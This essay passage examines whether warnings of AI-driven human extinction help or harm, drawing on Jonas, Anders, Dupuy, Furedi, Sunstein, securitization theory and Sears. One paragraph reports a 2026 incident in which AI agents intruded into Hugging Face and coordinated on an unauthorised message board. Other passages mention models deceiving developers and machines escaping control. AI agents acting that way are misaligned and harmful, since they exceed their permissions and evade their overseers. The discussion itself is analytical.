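Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also mislead. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each. Trump won the nomination. The method can give too low an estimate if each probability doesn't assume that the earlier steps have already happened, because a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start. Some routes to the outcome may also skip steps. The analyst Joe Carlsmith used the same method in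 2021 to estimate the risk from AI systems that seek power. According to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, he put it at roughly 5% by 2070 and raised this to more than 10% a year later. An argument with many steps needs evidence for each one, but the number of steps doesn't prove that the outcome is unlikely.

The appeal to 500 trillion lives also assumes that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. Baum and Barrett defend this premise but admit that many people reject it. Some may hold, for instance, that we have duties to people who will exist but no duty to bring people into existence, so people who are never born lose nothing. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, raises the more uncomfortable question of whether it would be good for humanity to continue. He suggests that our "abysmal treatment" of animals may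 be a bad omen for how we would treat artificial minds.

Expecting a very long future is also hard to reconcile with thinking that the present risk of extinction is high. If the chance of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average. For humanity to last Sagan's ten million years, the risk would have to fall to about one in 100,000 per century. A person who warns that this century is extremely dangerous and also counts trillions of descendants must therefore make a separate prediction, which may be right, that the danger will soon pass almost completely.

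Even if these doubts about the future are justified, extinction would kill the eight billion people alive now. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, distinguishes between minimising expected deaths and preserving humanity's long-term potential. Someone who cares only about the deaths still has a strong reason to prevent extinction.

But the case for preventing extinction justifies apocalyptic talk only if such talk makes extinction less likely. Epstein and Zhao, whom CEDA quotes in its debate file, argue that people can begin to prepare only once extinction has become a subject of "serious professional discourse". That is a good argument for conferences, research and plain speaking, but a much weaker one for apocalyptic framing, with its drones and "last chances".

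### Learning to be afraid

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the effects of modern technology reach further than our ability to predict them. He proposed using fear as a guide, a method he called a "heuristics of fear", in which we discover what we value by recoiling from its loss. Jonas writes, "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want" (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*).

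Jonas thought this gave us two duties. The first is to use science and imagination to work out what might happen to people who don't yet exist, and the second is to let the thought frighten us. The second takes practice, because a distant calamity doesn't frighten us the way a man with a knife does. For the same reason, Jonas worried less about nuclear war, which he thought ordinary fear could largely prevent, than about the slow ruin of the environment. He concluded that because the stakes are so high and our forecasts so poor, we should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. He accepted that people may gamble with many things, but never with the existence of humanity.

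Günther Anders, a friend of Jonas's from their student days, didn't believe that ordinary fear was enough to deal with even the bomb. His late-1950s text *Commandments in the Atomic Age* describes a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. We can repent the murder of one person and perhaps imagine the murder of ten, he writes, but "to destroy a hundred thousand people causes no difficulties whatsoever". Since imagination and feeling normally hold people back, the largest crimes meet the least resistance. Anders also blamed the division of labour. People assume that the bomb is a matter for politicians and generals, and don't feel afraid because somebody else is dealing with it.

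His remedy was to stretch the imagination by force. He told his readers to "have the courage to be afraid." *Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024) quotes another passage: "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself." He answered the complaint that people already lived in an age of fear by saying that they lived in an age of "inability to fear".

Anders wanted people's fear to match the size of a danger, but he did not consider its likelihood. This hardly mattered when he was writing about the hydrogen bomb, but his rule would require people to dread every imaginable end of the world equally. He also thought the fear should never stop. Even if governments destroyed every bomb, people would still know how to build one, so "the terror remains and so should your fear". He never considers how a lifetime of such fear would affect the people who followed his advice.

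Jonas's rule also fails when there are two competing prophecies of doom, because it is more useful for finding dangers than for ranking them. Baum and Barrett give the example of nuclear power, which could reduce the risk from climate change while increasing the risk from nuclear weapons. With AI, one person may fear a machine that escapes control, and another may fear an engineered plague that only better AI could stop. Giving priority to doom favours neither of them. They would have to ask which danger is more likely, and Jonas turned to fear because he distrusted the answers to such questions.

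### Noah's paradox

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy draws on both men. In a paper presented at Stanford in 2005, he argued that disbelief stops us from acting more than ignorance does: "we do not believe what we know." He quotes Henri Bergson's recollection that before August 1914 a European war had seemed both probable and impossible. When Germany declared war on France, Bergson was struck by how easily it had become real. Dupuy concludes that a warning that a catastrophe *might* happen leaves it seeming unreal in the same way. He proposes that we instead treat the catastrophe as part of a fixed future and look back at the present from the day after it.

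His model is a parable by Anders, which he retells in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of warning of a flood nobody believes in. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only the bereaved may wear, and goes into the city. People ask who has died, and he says they have. They ask when, and he says tomorrow. He has come to mourn them today, because the day after tomorrow nobody will be left to do it. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build an ark, so that the prophecy "may become false".

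The carpenter's offer contains the paradox. To get people to act, Noah has to convince them that the flood will kill them. If they believe him and save themselves, his prediction of certain death turns out to be false. But if their deaths really were certain, nothing they did could prevent them, and the carpenter's offer would be pointless.

Most people would escape the paradox by treating the warning as conditional. It describes what will happen unless someone acts, so preventing the disaster doesn't make it false. Dupuy mentions radio traffic reports, which announce a jam partly to keep drivers away from it. But he thinks conditional warnings make disaster too easy to disbelieve, because they present it as one possible future among others that are all more pleasant.

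Dupuy's own solution is to keep the catastrophe in the fixed future as an accident. People should picture a future terrible and believable enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident". If the accident has a very small probability ε, prevention fails with probability ε and succeeds with probability 1 − ε. Dupuy claims that it succeeds *because* it might fail. If ε were zero, the catastrophe would disappear from the future, and so would the fear that had made people act. He compares the two outcomes to superposed states in quantum mechanics and denies that they are branches.

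Dupuy's psychology is more persuasive than his metaphysics. We can keep his small probability without a fixed future by saying that the danger will remain even if we act well. The carpenter seems to understand Noah this way, because someone who believed the future was fixed would have no reason to help build. Listeners who took the fatalism literally might give up, though only evidence about real audiences could show how many would.

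Talking about the future as settled also tempts the speaker into false confidence. In his 2005 paper, Dupuy predicted that the age of cheap fossil fuels would soon end, that the world would panic when it noticed, and that global warming would be far worse than people had recently imagined. "None of what I have just said is uncertain," he wrote. His climate warning was well founded, but twenty years later the world was producing more oil than when he wrote.

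Jonas and Dupuy identify a real injustice to people who sound alarms. If a warning works, the disaster doesn't happen, and the person who gave it looks foolish. Jonas wrote of such alarmists, "To have been wrong may be their merit." The "may" matters because a warning that worked and a false alarm both end with nothing happening, so an uneventful outcome neither vindicates nor refutes the alarmist. To tell the two apart, we have to look at what people did after the warning. When computers kept working on 1 January 2000, the case for the earlier warnings rested on the faults that programmers had found and repaired.

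### Saying what one believes

Someone could reject every argument so far and still think that people should name extinction, simply because they think it might happen. If a speaker sincerely believes there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone, the people in danger have a claim to know, since their lives and their governments' choices are at stake. A speaker who plays the danger down to keep them calm or to seem respectable is deceiving them, even if every sentence is true, because the speaker is deliberately giving them a false idea of what he or she thinks.

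Suppose a researcher who privately puts the risk at 30% tells a reporter that "some experts have concerns". The statement is accurate, but it misleads the reporter about how high the researcher thinks the risk is.

The argument for candour was made about nuclear weapons and climate change before it was made about AI. Dupuy accused climate experts of telling governments what they knew but not the public, for fear of causing a panic. Anders objected to cheerful names for terrible things, and called it fraud to name a hydrogen bomb test "Operation Grandpa". He also denied that anyone could claim special authority on the end of the world, and concluded that everyone had "the same right and the same duty" to warn.

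A commenter discussing Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought its 5% estimate was much too low. The commenter also worried that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation, had a record of "low-balling probabilities" of AI risk in public. One person's comment doesn't establish that they did. But if they did, readers who took those numbers as sincere had reason to complain, whatever the true risk is.

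People who warn of extinction can reply to critics that a warning's bad effects aren't enough to justify misleading people about their own safety. This reply rests on candour and couldn't be made from the size of the stakes. Hearing a diagnosis can do a patient real harm, but doctors no longer accept that as a reason to hide it.

But doctors also choose their words, and the argument for candour doesn't settle how to describe the risk. It rules out lying but doesn't require graphic descriptions of death. Speaking calmly is deceptive only if the speaker does it to suggest that they think the risk is small. Candour also rules out exaggeration. A person who thinks the chance is 5% and says "we are all going to die" has misled the audience, just as the researcher with the 30% estimate did. A sincere statement shows only what the speaker believes, so a candid speaker should also say how weak the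 grounds for that belief are.

Jonas doubted that people in rich countries would give up their comforts voluntarily, and considered whether leaders might need Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public good. "If the truth is too hard to bear," he wrote, "then the good lie must do service." But he also hoped that this view underestimated people, and that "the grim truth can also inspire". Dinneen reads the passages on deception, and others on benevolent tyranny, as warnings, meant to make people change their habits now by describing what they may have to put up with later. That reading is kinder to Jonas, but it means he frightened readers with proposals he didn't quite mean, which is hard to reconcile with candour.

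### When a warning is worth making

An honest warning may still do harm, so the speaker needs some way of deciding whether to give it. A simple test is whether the reduction in risk, multiplied by the size of the loss, is greater than the harm the warning does.

If a warning lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 lives, counting only the eight billion people now alive. This figure is an average, since the warning will almost certainly change nothing but has a tiny chance of saving everyone. Even if the fear and despair it caused did as much damage as 1,000 deaths, the warning would still be well worth making. Its benefit would equal that damage if it lowered the risk by just one in eight million.

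The warning could also backfire, perhaps by persuading a government to race for the technology it describes. If it raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, on top of the 1,000. Using Sagan's 500 trillion lives instead of eight billion doesn't settle whether to give the warning, because the possible gain and loss both become 500 million. High stakes make it more important to know whether a warning lowers or raises the risk, but they aren't evidence either way. Debaters have the same problem when both teams claim that extinction is at stake. The 3NR calls comparing the size of impacts useless in such rounds, and says each team has usually read at least three extinction impacts by the final speeches.

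The expected benefit shrinks quickly when the speaker is unsure whether a warning lowers or raises the risk. A speaker who is 51% sure that it lowers the risk by one in a million, and 49% sure that it raises the risk by the same amount, can expect to save only 160 lives. That is less than the 1,000 deaths' worth of harm, so the speaker should keep quiet or find a better warning.

Silence is rarely the only alternative to a frightening warning, so finding a better warning will often be the right choice. Suppose the frightening version saves 8,000 expected lives and does harm equivalent to losing 1,000, for a net gain of 7,000. A calmer version that achieves nine-tenths of the risk reduction with a tenth of the harm saves 7,200 and does harm equivalent to losing 100, for a net gain of 7,100. Both pass the test of doing more good than silence, but the calmer one is better. These numbers are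 invented, and no study could detect a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction. The test is useful mainly because a speaker who applies it must explain how the warning would lower the risk and what would be lost by using a milder one.

Critics object that such arithmetic could excuse almost any rhetoric. If one in eight million is enough to outweigh 1,000 deaths, a speaker can justify a faked study or a smear against an opponent by guessing that it helps a little. In CEDA's file, the geographer Elizabeth Olson quotes the philosopher Slavoj Žižek on the "war on terror", in which the stakes seemed high enough to require "a suspension of ordinary ethical concerns". *Democratising Risk* asks scholars of extinction how they will keep others from misusing the catastrophes they study to justify dangerous actions.

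Defenders can reply that the calculation must include every harm, including the loss of trust when people discover a lie and their refusal to listen to the next warning. Counting those harms, most lies can be expected to do more harm than good. But that doesn't make lying wrong when the liar expects to get away with it, and people who believe they are saving the world are poor judges of whether they will. A firmer answer is to apply the test only to honest warnings, which means accepting a limit that doesn't come from the calculation. Schell, who ruled out crimes even to prevent extinction, needed such a limit too, because an infinite loss would outweigh any crime.

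## The argument that doom talk feeds a culture of fear

The sociologist Frank Furedi has argued since 1997 that warnings of catastrophe do cumulative harm by leading people to see life as a series of threats. If he is right, assessing each warning separately misses most of the harm. An open letter about AI could add to it even if none of its readers lost sleep over the letter.

### Fear as a way of looking at things

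Furedi (2002), in *Culture of Fear*, defines a culture of fear by the belief "that humanity is confronted by powerful destructive forces" that threaten everyday life. Academy of Ideas' *Fear Psychosis and the Cult of Safety* (2022) quotes his later explanation: "This does not mean that people are perpetually scared or fearful". Instead, they look first for what could go wrong and lose sight of what might go well. For example, a passenger who spends a cheap long-haul flight doing exercises against blood clots may feel relaxed, but has started to think of travel as a health problem.

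Furedi traces the change through the word "risk". In the eighteenth century, Samuel Johnson wrote of risking a small certainty for the chance of a large gain. A risk was something people chose, and it could be a good one. Experts now describe people as "at risk", which Furedi compares to a fixed attribute such as foot size. On this view, danger exists whatever people do, so the sensible course is to avoid it.

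He thinks this outlook lowers trust. Fewer than 100 American children a year were kidnapped by strangers, according to the FBI, yet nearly half the schoolchildren in an Ohio study expected to be kidnapped. Campaigns against "stranger danger" taught British parents to suspect the adults who might have kept an eye on their children. He thinks it also lowers ambition, because a society that prizes safety admires people more for enduring hardship than for taking chances. And people who think of themselves as damaged or powerless stop expecting to change anything, especially if they have few ties to others who might act with them.

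Talk of human extinction is the extreme case. Furedi wrote that people had announced threats to human survival so often during the 1990s that expecting an apocalypse had become "rather banal". Norman Lewis extended the argument to AI within days of the 2023 extinction statement. In *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023), an article for the online magazine spiked, he accused the elites who feared AI of holding a degraded view of humanity.

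This argument fits some warnings better than others. A forecaster who says superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does implies that the audience can only watch. But a campaigner for a treaty assumes that governments can halt one of the richest industries in the world, which takes a high expectation of human agency. Doom talk also hasn't made the people closest to it timid, since the company heads who signed the statement went on building AI.

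Furedi's own account of causes also weakens the case against any single warning. In *Cómo funciona el miedo*, the Spanish translation of his 2018 book *How Fear Works*, Furedi (2022) rejects the popular idea that the media created the culture of fear. He argues that journalists draw on a "cultural script", a shared set of rules about what to fear and how to show it, and that their apocalyptic language mainly reinforces an existing fatalism. In Claremont Review of Books' *The Only Thing We Have to Fear*, he attributes much of the problem to the loss of a shared morality, which used to tell people how to face danger. If that is the cause, people would soon find something else to dread even if AI researchers stopped giving warnings. A warning might still make matters slightly worse, but Furedi offers no way to estimate by how much. Kritik teams face the same difficulty when their opponents argue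 that the harm isn't unique.

### Afraid of the wrong things

The sociologist Barry Glassner published a book with the same main title in 1999, but he objects less to fear itself than to its targets. He argues that Americans worry too much about road rage, teenage mothers and black men, and too little about hunger and inequality. He blames the people who profit from these fears. New Savanna's *We Live in a Culture of Fear* (2016) quotes him as saying that "immense power and money await those who tap into our moral insecurities". Glassner also borrows the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea that a society picks out certain dangers from an almost endless supply because they offend its morals or give it a reason to criticise groups it dislikes.

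Glassner and Furedi disagree about climate change. The publicity for Glassner's *The Culture of Fear* names it among the "true threats" from which panics distract us, while Furedi lists global warming alongside killer asteroids as a danger that a fearful culture inflates. Judging whether fear of climate change is misplaced requires evidence about the climate, which theories of fear can't provide, and the same is true of AI.

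Some of their judgments about particular dangers have held up better than others. Furedi was right to call the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism a scare, and it led parents to leave children unprotected. But he treated blood clots from long flights as a scare too, and a World Health Organization project later found that travelling for more than four hours roughly doubles the risk, though the risk remains small. Glassner thought the media exaggerated teenage suicide. In Contexts' *Twenty Years in a Culture of Fear*, the sociologist Daniel Harrison notes that the rate has since risen from the 1 in 10,000 that Glassner reported to 1.4 in 10,000. That doesn't prove Glassner wrong in 1999, but his reassurance would have misled anyone who still relied on it twenty years later. Alexander, in *The future of stupid fears*, still finds most of Glassner's book current,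 except for some examples such as the panics over air safety before September 2001.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more useful here, because he describes specific errors that people can check for. His book *Laws of Fear* includes these:

- People judge a danger likely if examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.
- They fix on the worst case and ignore how improbable it is (probability neglect).
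- They dislike losing what they have, and they trust nature more than human inventions.
- They forget that preventing one risk can create another.

Fear of AI could involve any of these. Audiences have seen many murderous robots in films, and a vivid account of drones hunting survivors may frighten someone as much at a probability of one in a million as at one in twenty. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, argue that fear makes people neglect probability in this way. But availability can also weaken a warning. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may find one harder to take seriously than a plane crash.

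Sunstein's best-known target is the strong precautionary principle, which would forbid any step that might cause serious harm. He objects that because there are risks on all sides, the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. Jonas's rule of giving priority to the prophecy of doom fails for much the same reason. Yet in *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money "to prevent a small chance of complete disaster", and he compares precaution to insurance. His criticism therefore applies mainly to people who just say "last chance" without giving a probability for extinction or weighing the downsides of the proposed remedy.

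### Calling it a panic

Sociologists call an outcry against a person, group or condition a "moral panic" when it is far out of proportion to the harm done. In Stanley Cohen's model from the 1970s, a minor incident attracts lurid coverage, politicians and other public figures condemn the culprits, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the outcry. The culprits become "folk devils", whom respectable people can blame for troubles with deeper causes.

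The policy analyst Adam Thierer uses "technopanic" for intense public, political and academic reactions to new media or technologies. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) trace the AI technopanic from a Google engineer's 2022 claim that a chatbot was sentient, through a journalist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing, to the extinction letters and a *Time* cover reading "THE END OF HUMANITY". They concede that algorithms "can pose real threats" and that many critics argue calmly. But they argue that scare tactics crowd out calm criticism and push governments towards rules that would stop useful inventions.

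They list four signs of the panic mentality: quasi-religious language, repeated references to dystopian films followed by sympathy for violence or revolt, demands for sweeping regulation, and silence about the downsides. The first and last are reasonable signs. The third makes the diagnosis circular, because anyone who calmly concludes that AI needs strict international control shows a symptom of panic by saying so. Their leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The proposal is extreme, but Yudkowsky acknowledged its downside, saying openly that it meant accepting some risk of nuclear war.

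The publisher, the Abundance Institute, campaigns for policies that let new technologies flourish, and Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government. These aims matter because the paper sets out to expose the incentives behind other people's rhetoric, though they don't make its argument wrong. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the lead author, makes a stronger point in *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (Techdirt, 2023), where she mocks the technology critic Tristan Harris for treating a comparison between AI and nuclear power as evidence.

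In November 2026, Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix published *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, whose title echoes graffiti on the window of a Montréal building. Luccioni had called extinction "very hypothetical" in 2023. Like Thierer, the two describe a moral panic, but their politics are nearly the reverse of his, and they want companies held to account.

In Cohen's model, outsiders raise the alarm about a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI panic inverts this, because the heads and investors of the leading laboratories raise the alarm about their own products. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation makes it seem powerful, which attracts money, and makes insiders look like the only people qualified to govern it. Insiders also benefit from the vagueness of the term "AI". Because it covers chatbots, climate models, data centres and imaginary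 superintelligences, people come to picture one creature with a will of its own and forget the managers who decided what to build. Protesters who attack "AI" in general may strengthen that picture and make the companies' marketing more persuasive. Questions about who owns the data or uses the water then look like engineering problems. This is a form of depoliticisation, in which a matter people could decide together comes to seem as if it has only one answer.

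Their point about vagueness is good, and heeding it would improve many protests and some laws. But they describe opposition to data centres in one place as a direct response to strained power grids and lost jobs, and in another as part of a panic that feeds corporate hype. The second description doesn't fit people who object to gas turbines next door, because they aren't panicking about a fictional being.

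The argument also understates how real the supposedly fictional being is. Luccioni and LaCroix cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and say that talk of "rogue" agents disguised an ordinary failure of corporate security. Security did fail, but the evaluation group METR also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after communicating on an unauthorised message board. Describing what the agents did needn't excuse the company. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

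Both papers use "panic" for a reaction out of proportion to the danger, so whether the word applies depends on how large the danger is. A critic can compare the fear of kidnapping with the number of victims. A catastrophe that hasn't happened can only be forecast, and the two sides disagree about the forecast. A critic can still show that a particular headline misreports its source, or that a speaker won't discuss costs. But calling the whole concern a panic assumes that the danger is small, and a critic needs to argue for that because it is the point in dispute.

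### The doomsdays that didn't come

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses history to argue that the danger is small. It dismisses fear of AI as one more panic after many that came to nothing. In 1964, for example, the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. The commentary also cites people in the early 1970s who thought the planet couldn't sustain four billion people. It now has eight billion.

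If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Every extinction forecast that people can check has therefore failed, whether past dangers were negligible or humanity was very lucky. This makes the record of failures weaker evidence against new forecasts than it seems.

People who have outlived many supposedly near-certain dooms still have some evidence that most were not near-certain. The reasoning is the same as in a well-known story by the philosopher John Leslie, whose book on human extinction Furedi ridicules. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner wouldn't be alive to wonder why if they had hit, but should still suspect that they never meant to.

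How strongly humanity's survival counts against warnings of extinction depends on how confident the warnings were. Suppose ten independent warnings each gave a 50% chance of extinction. If they were all accurate, humanity had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving, so our survival suggests that the figures were too high. If each gave a 5% chance, humanity would survive all ten about 60% of the time, so our survival is little evidence against them. The record therefore counts heavily against predictions of certain doom, but hardly at all against the 5% estimate given by the median researcher in the 2023 survey.

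Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to judge because people survive to record both the hits and the misses. The famine forecasts were misses, though partly because plant breeders greatly raised yields of wheat and rice. There have been hits too. In 2001 Furedi counted scientists' warnings of global influenza among the signs of a fearful culture. The pandemic that killed millions from 2020 came from a different virus, but people who had prepared for influenza were better placed than people who had dismissed the warnings. Even a complete tally would mostly cover food, population and disease, so it would be little help in judging whether engineers can control a machine more capable than they are.

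As Jonas pointed out, people sometimes avert a disaster by heeding the warning. Furedi quotes Leslie's list of threats, which includes the destruction of the ozone layer, as an example of inflated danger. Governments had already agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. Scientists had measured the hole over Antarctica and later measured the decline of those chemicals in the atmosphere, so there is direct evidence that the alarm was justified.

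The year 2000 bug is harder to judge. Furedi called it "the product of human imagination" in 2002, but in the later book he treats it as a risk that had technical solutions, which is closer to the truth. The fault was real. In Sheffield, it caused errors in calculating the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, who then received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had spent far less on repairs, also had little trouble. The doomsday stories may have been exaggerated even though programmers fixed a real problem.

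### Has anyone become more afraid?

In his 2007 spiked essay *The only thing we have to fear is the 'culture of fear' itself*, Furedi leaves open whether the quantity of fears has increased: "Maybe it has; maybe it has not." He argues that fear means different things in different periods, and that people now feel freer to admit to it. An American pilot shot down over Bosnia in 1995 called himself a scared little bunny at a press conference. Pilots in the Second World War were probably no braver, but nobody encouraged them to talk that way.

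Furedi relies instead on word counts. British newspapers used "at risk" 2,037 times in 1994 and 18,003 times in 2000, and "extinction" appeared in the *Guardian* 93 times in 1988 and 602 times in 2016. These counts are weak evidence. They can rise because databases add newspapers over the years, as Furedi acknowledges for one database. Many of the *Guardian*'s uses of "extinction" presumably referred to animals, so the increase could reflect a more fearful culture or more species dying out.

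Polls about AI are more direct evidence. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023. The extinction letters appeared during that interval and may have contributed to the rise. But in the same months, millions of people first tried ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, and read many stories about cheating and lost jobs. In June 2025 the figure was 50%, no higher than in 2023 despite two more years of warnings, some much more lurid than the 2023 statement.

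The hostility to AI in 2026 seems to have more immediate causes than talk of doom. Luccioni and LaCroix cite polls in which most Americans oppose building more data centres, and a survey of visual artists in which 99% disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all. Artists who are losing commissions have reason to dislike AI whatever they believe about superintelligence.

Furedi found something similar in 2009, when he and his colleagues asked people in the European Union what frightened them. They named prices, unemployment and economic insecurity, and put terrorism far down the list despite years of dramatic coverage. He uses this to show that the media don't dictate what audiences fear, but the finding also makes it less likely that talk of AI doom has reshaped how ordinary people live. His theory could still be right, since a culture of fear might work mainly through schools, insurers and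 regulators. To test it on AI, a researcher would have to find out whether people who took the extinction warnings seriously became less trusting or less willing to start something new, which Pew's question about concern and excitement doesn't measure.

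## Existential threats and emergency powers

Frightened citizens may let their governments do things they would normally forbid. If a danger threatens everyone's survival, a leader can argue that there is no time for debate, that the courts must not interfere and that anyone who objects is putting the rest at risk. Critics who raise this concern worry most about warnings that people believe.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

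The argument is most developed in the work of the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars that formed around the city's peace research institute. In the 1990s many of their colleagues wanted to extend the idea of "security" from armies to poverty, human rights and the environment. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the group's main book, by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, argues that this is risky because calling something a security problem invites the state to treat it like a war. The book examines what happens when someone describes a problem that way.

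They called the process securitization. A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, says that something people value is in mortal danger. This "referent object" is often the state, but it can be a religious community, an industry or the planet's climate. The speaker then asks for a measure that the usual rules wouldn't allow, claiming "a right to use whatever means are necessary" (the book, quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept*, 2025). An audience has to agree for the securitization to succeed. If it refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains.

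Buzan and his co-authors treated such a claim as a "speech act", an idea that goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin. One of Austin's examples was saying "I do" at a wedding, which changes the couple's situation instead of just describing it. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, but governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war after 11 September 2001.

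A speaker can call something an emergency and still want an ordinary law. Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency", but the ban he wants would have to pass Congress, where legislators can debate, amend or ignore it.

The Copenhagen School usually prefers ordinary politics. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2011) quotes its members calling a return to normal bargaining the best "long-range option". Ordinary politics lets opponents argue and people change their minds. In an emergency, a government can claim the right to keep information secret, so the public may never learn the facts that would make it want the emergency to end. George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretapping without warrants in October 2001, and Americans couldn't object until newspapers revealed it four years later. Emergencies also spread between countries. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours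 can't be sure it won't attack, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe.

This preference has exceptions. Some critics of the school think the climate crisis is so dire that governments should securitize it. Hansen also describes research on Sierra Leone, where nobody regarded the women who had fought in the civil war as a security problem, so they went without the money and attention that male ex-fighters received.

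### Dangers that don't depend on words

Thierry Balzacq, whose remark about typhoons appears in CEDA's debate file, thinks the Copenhagen School overstates the power of words. In a 2005 article he distinguished two kinds of threat. Some exist because people treat them as threats, while "brute" threats can wreck a whole community whatever anyone calls them. A machine that escaped control and killed everyone would be a brute threat. He also argued that how persuasive speakers are depends on circumstances. A minister who warns of invasion is more convincing when foreign troops are at the border.

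The theory can help explain why a government treats AI as an emergency, but his objection shows that it can't establish whether the government is right. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a successful securitization shows only that somebody was persuasive. It doesn't show whether the danger is real.

In 2012, the political scientist Olaf Corry suggested treating a danger as a risk to manage instead of a threat to defeat. A threat usually has an enemy behind it and seems imminent, so it calls for defence, often in secret. A risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm, so it calls for monitoring, safety margins and better preparation. For example, someone who sees AI as a threat might say that China is about to build a decisive weapon and propose a crash programme to build it first. Someone who sees it as a risk might propose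 testing models before release, on the grounds that developers can't reliably tell when a model is deceiving them.

The milder-sounding approach of managing a risk also has drawbacks. A risk never falls quite to zero, so managing it has no clear end, as a war does when the enemy is defeated. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour the risk approach but accept that it can make insecurity feel permanent and lead people to police themselves.

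### Humanity or the nation

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so often fail to act on dangers that threaten everyone. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy to protect humankind as a whole, because treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. Sears finished a doctoral dissertation on the question shortly before he died in March 2023. A memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, reproduces its abstract.

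Buzan and Wæver used the term "macrosecuritization" for framing a danger as a threat to something larger than a nation. Sears studied attempts to frame dangers as threats to all of humanity. He argued that the result depends on the great powers, because no world government can act for everyone. They may act together if they agree that the danger threatens them all, but they fail to do so when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears thought that which fear is stronger depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders personally believe about the danger.

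Sears examined three cases in detail. The first was the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority was in charge, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed. The second was the Biological Weapons Convention, negotiated between 1968 and 1972, which banned a whole class of weapons. The third was AI from 2014 onwards. He looked more briefly at other dangers, including the ozone hole and nuclear winter, where appeals to humanity's survival had some success.

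The cases fit his theory, but there are few of them, and they don't show that the framing made the difference. Rivalry might have caused both the nationalist language and the failure. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, and it is hard to see how different language would have overcome that. Biological weapons were easier to give up because military planners doubted their usefulness, and Richard Nixon had already renounced the American arsenal in 1969. Even then, the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, with no inspectors to detect it. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power will probably find it as hard to give up as the bomb.

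Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that the nuclear powers' idea of national security undermines its own central aim, survival. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) studied nuclear weapons and climate change in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* and found that policymakers tend to "eternalize" such dangers, a word that suggests living with them rather than treating them as emergencies to end. Considine (2025) questions in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* whether survival should be the goal of politics, since nuclear states now seek it by threatening total annihilation.

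### One danger, two opposite policies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected superintelligence within about a decade and accepted that it might escape control. But he wrote that superintelligence was "a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the government to take over the work in a secret effort called "the Project". He worried most that China or another adversary might steal the crucial models just before they began to improve themselves. He dismissed a pause as "clearly not the way".

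The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe the race with China and only one clearly describes AI's danger to the human species.

Someone who follows Sears can start from the same forecast and reach nearly the opposite policy. If the main danger is that China builds superintelligence first, the United States should work faster, keep its methods secret and treat foreign inspectors as spies. If the main danger is that anyone builds it before they can control it, the United States should slow down, let inspectors in and treat China as a partner whose agreement it needs. Each policy looks reckless to supporters of the other, because slowing down gives the rival a chance to win and speeding up leaves less time to make superintelligence safe.

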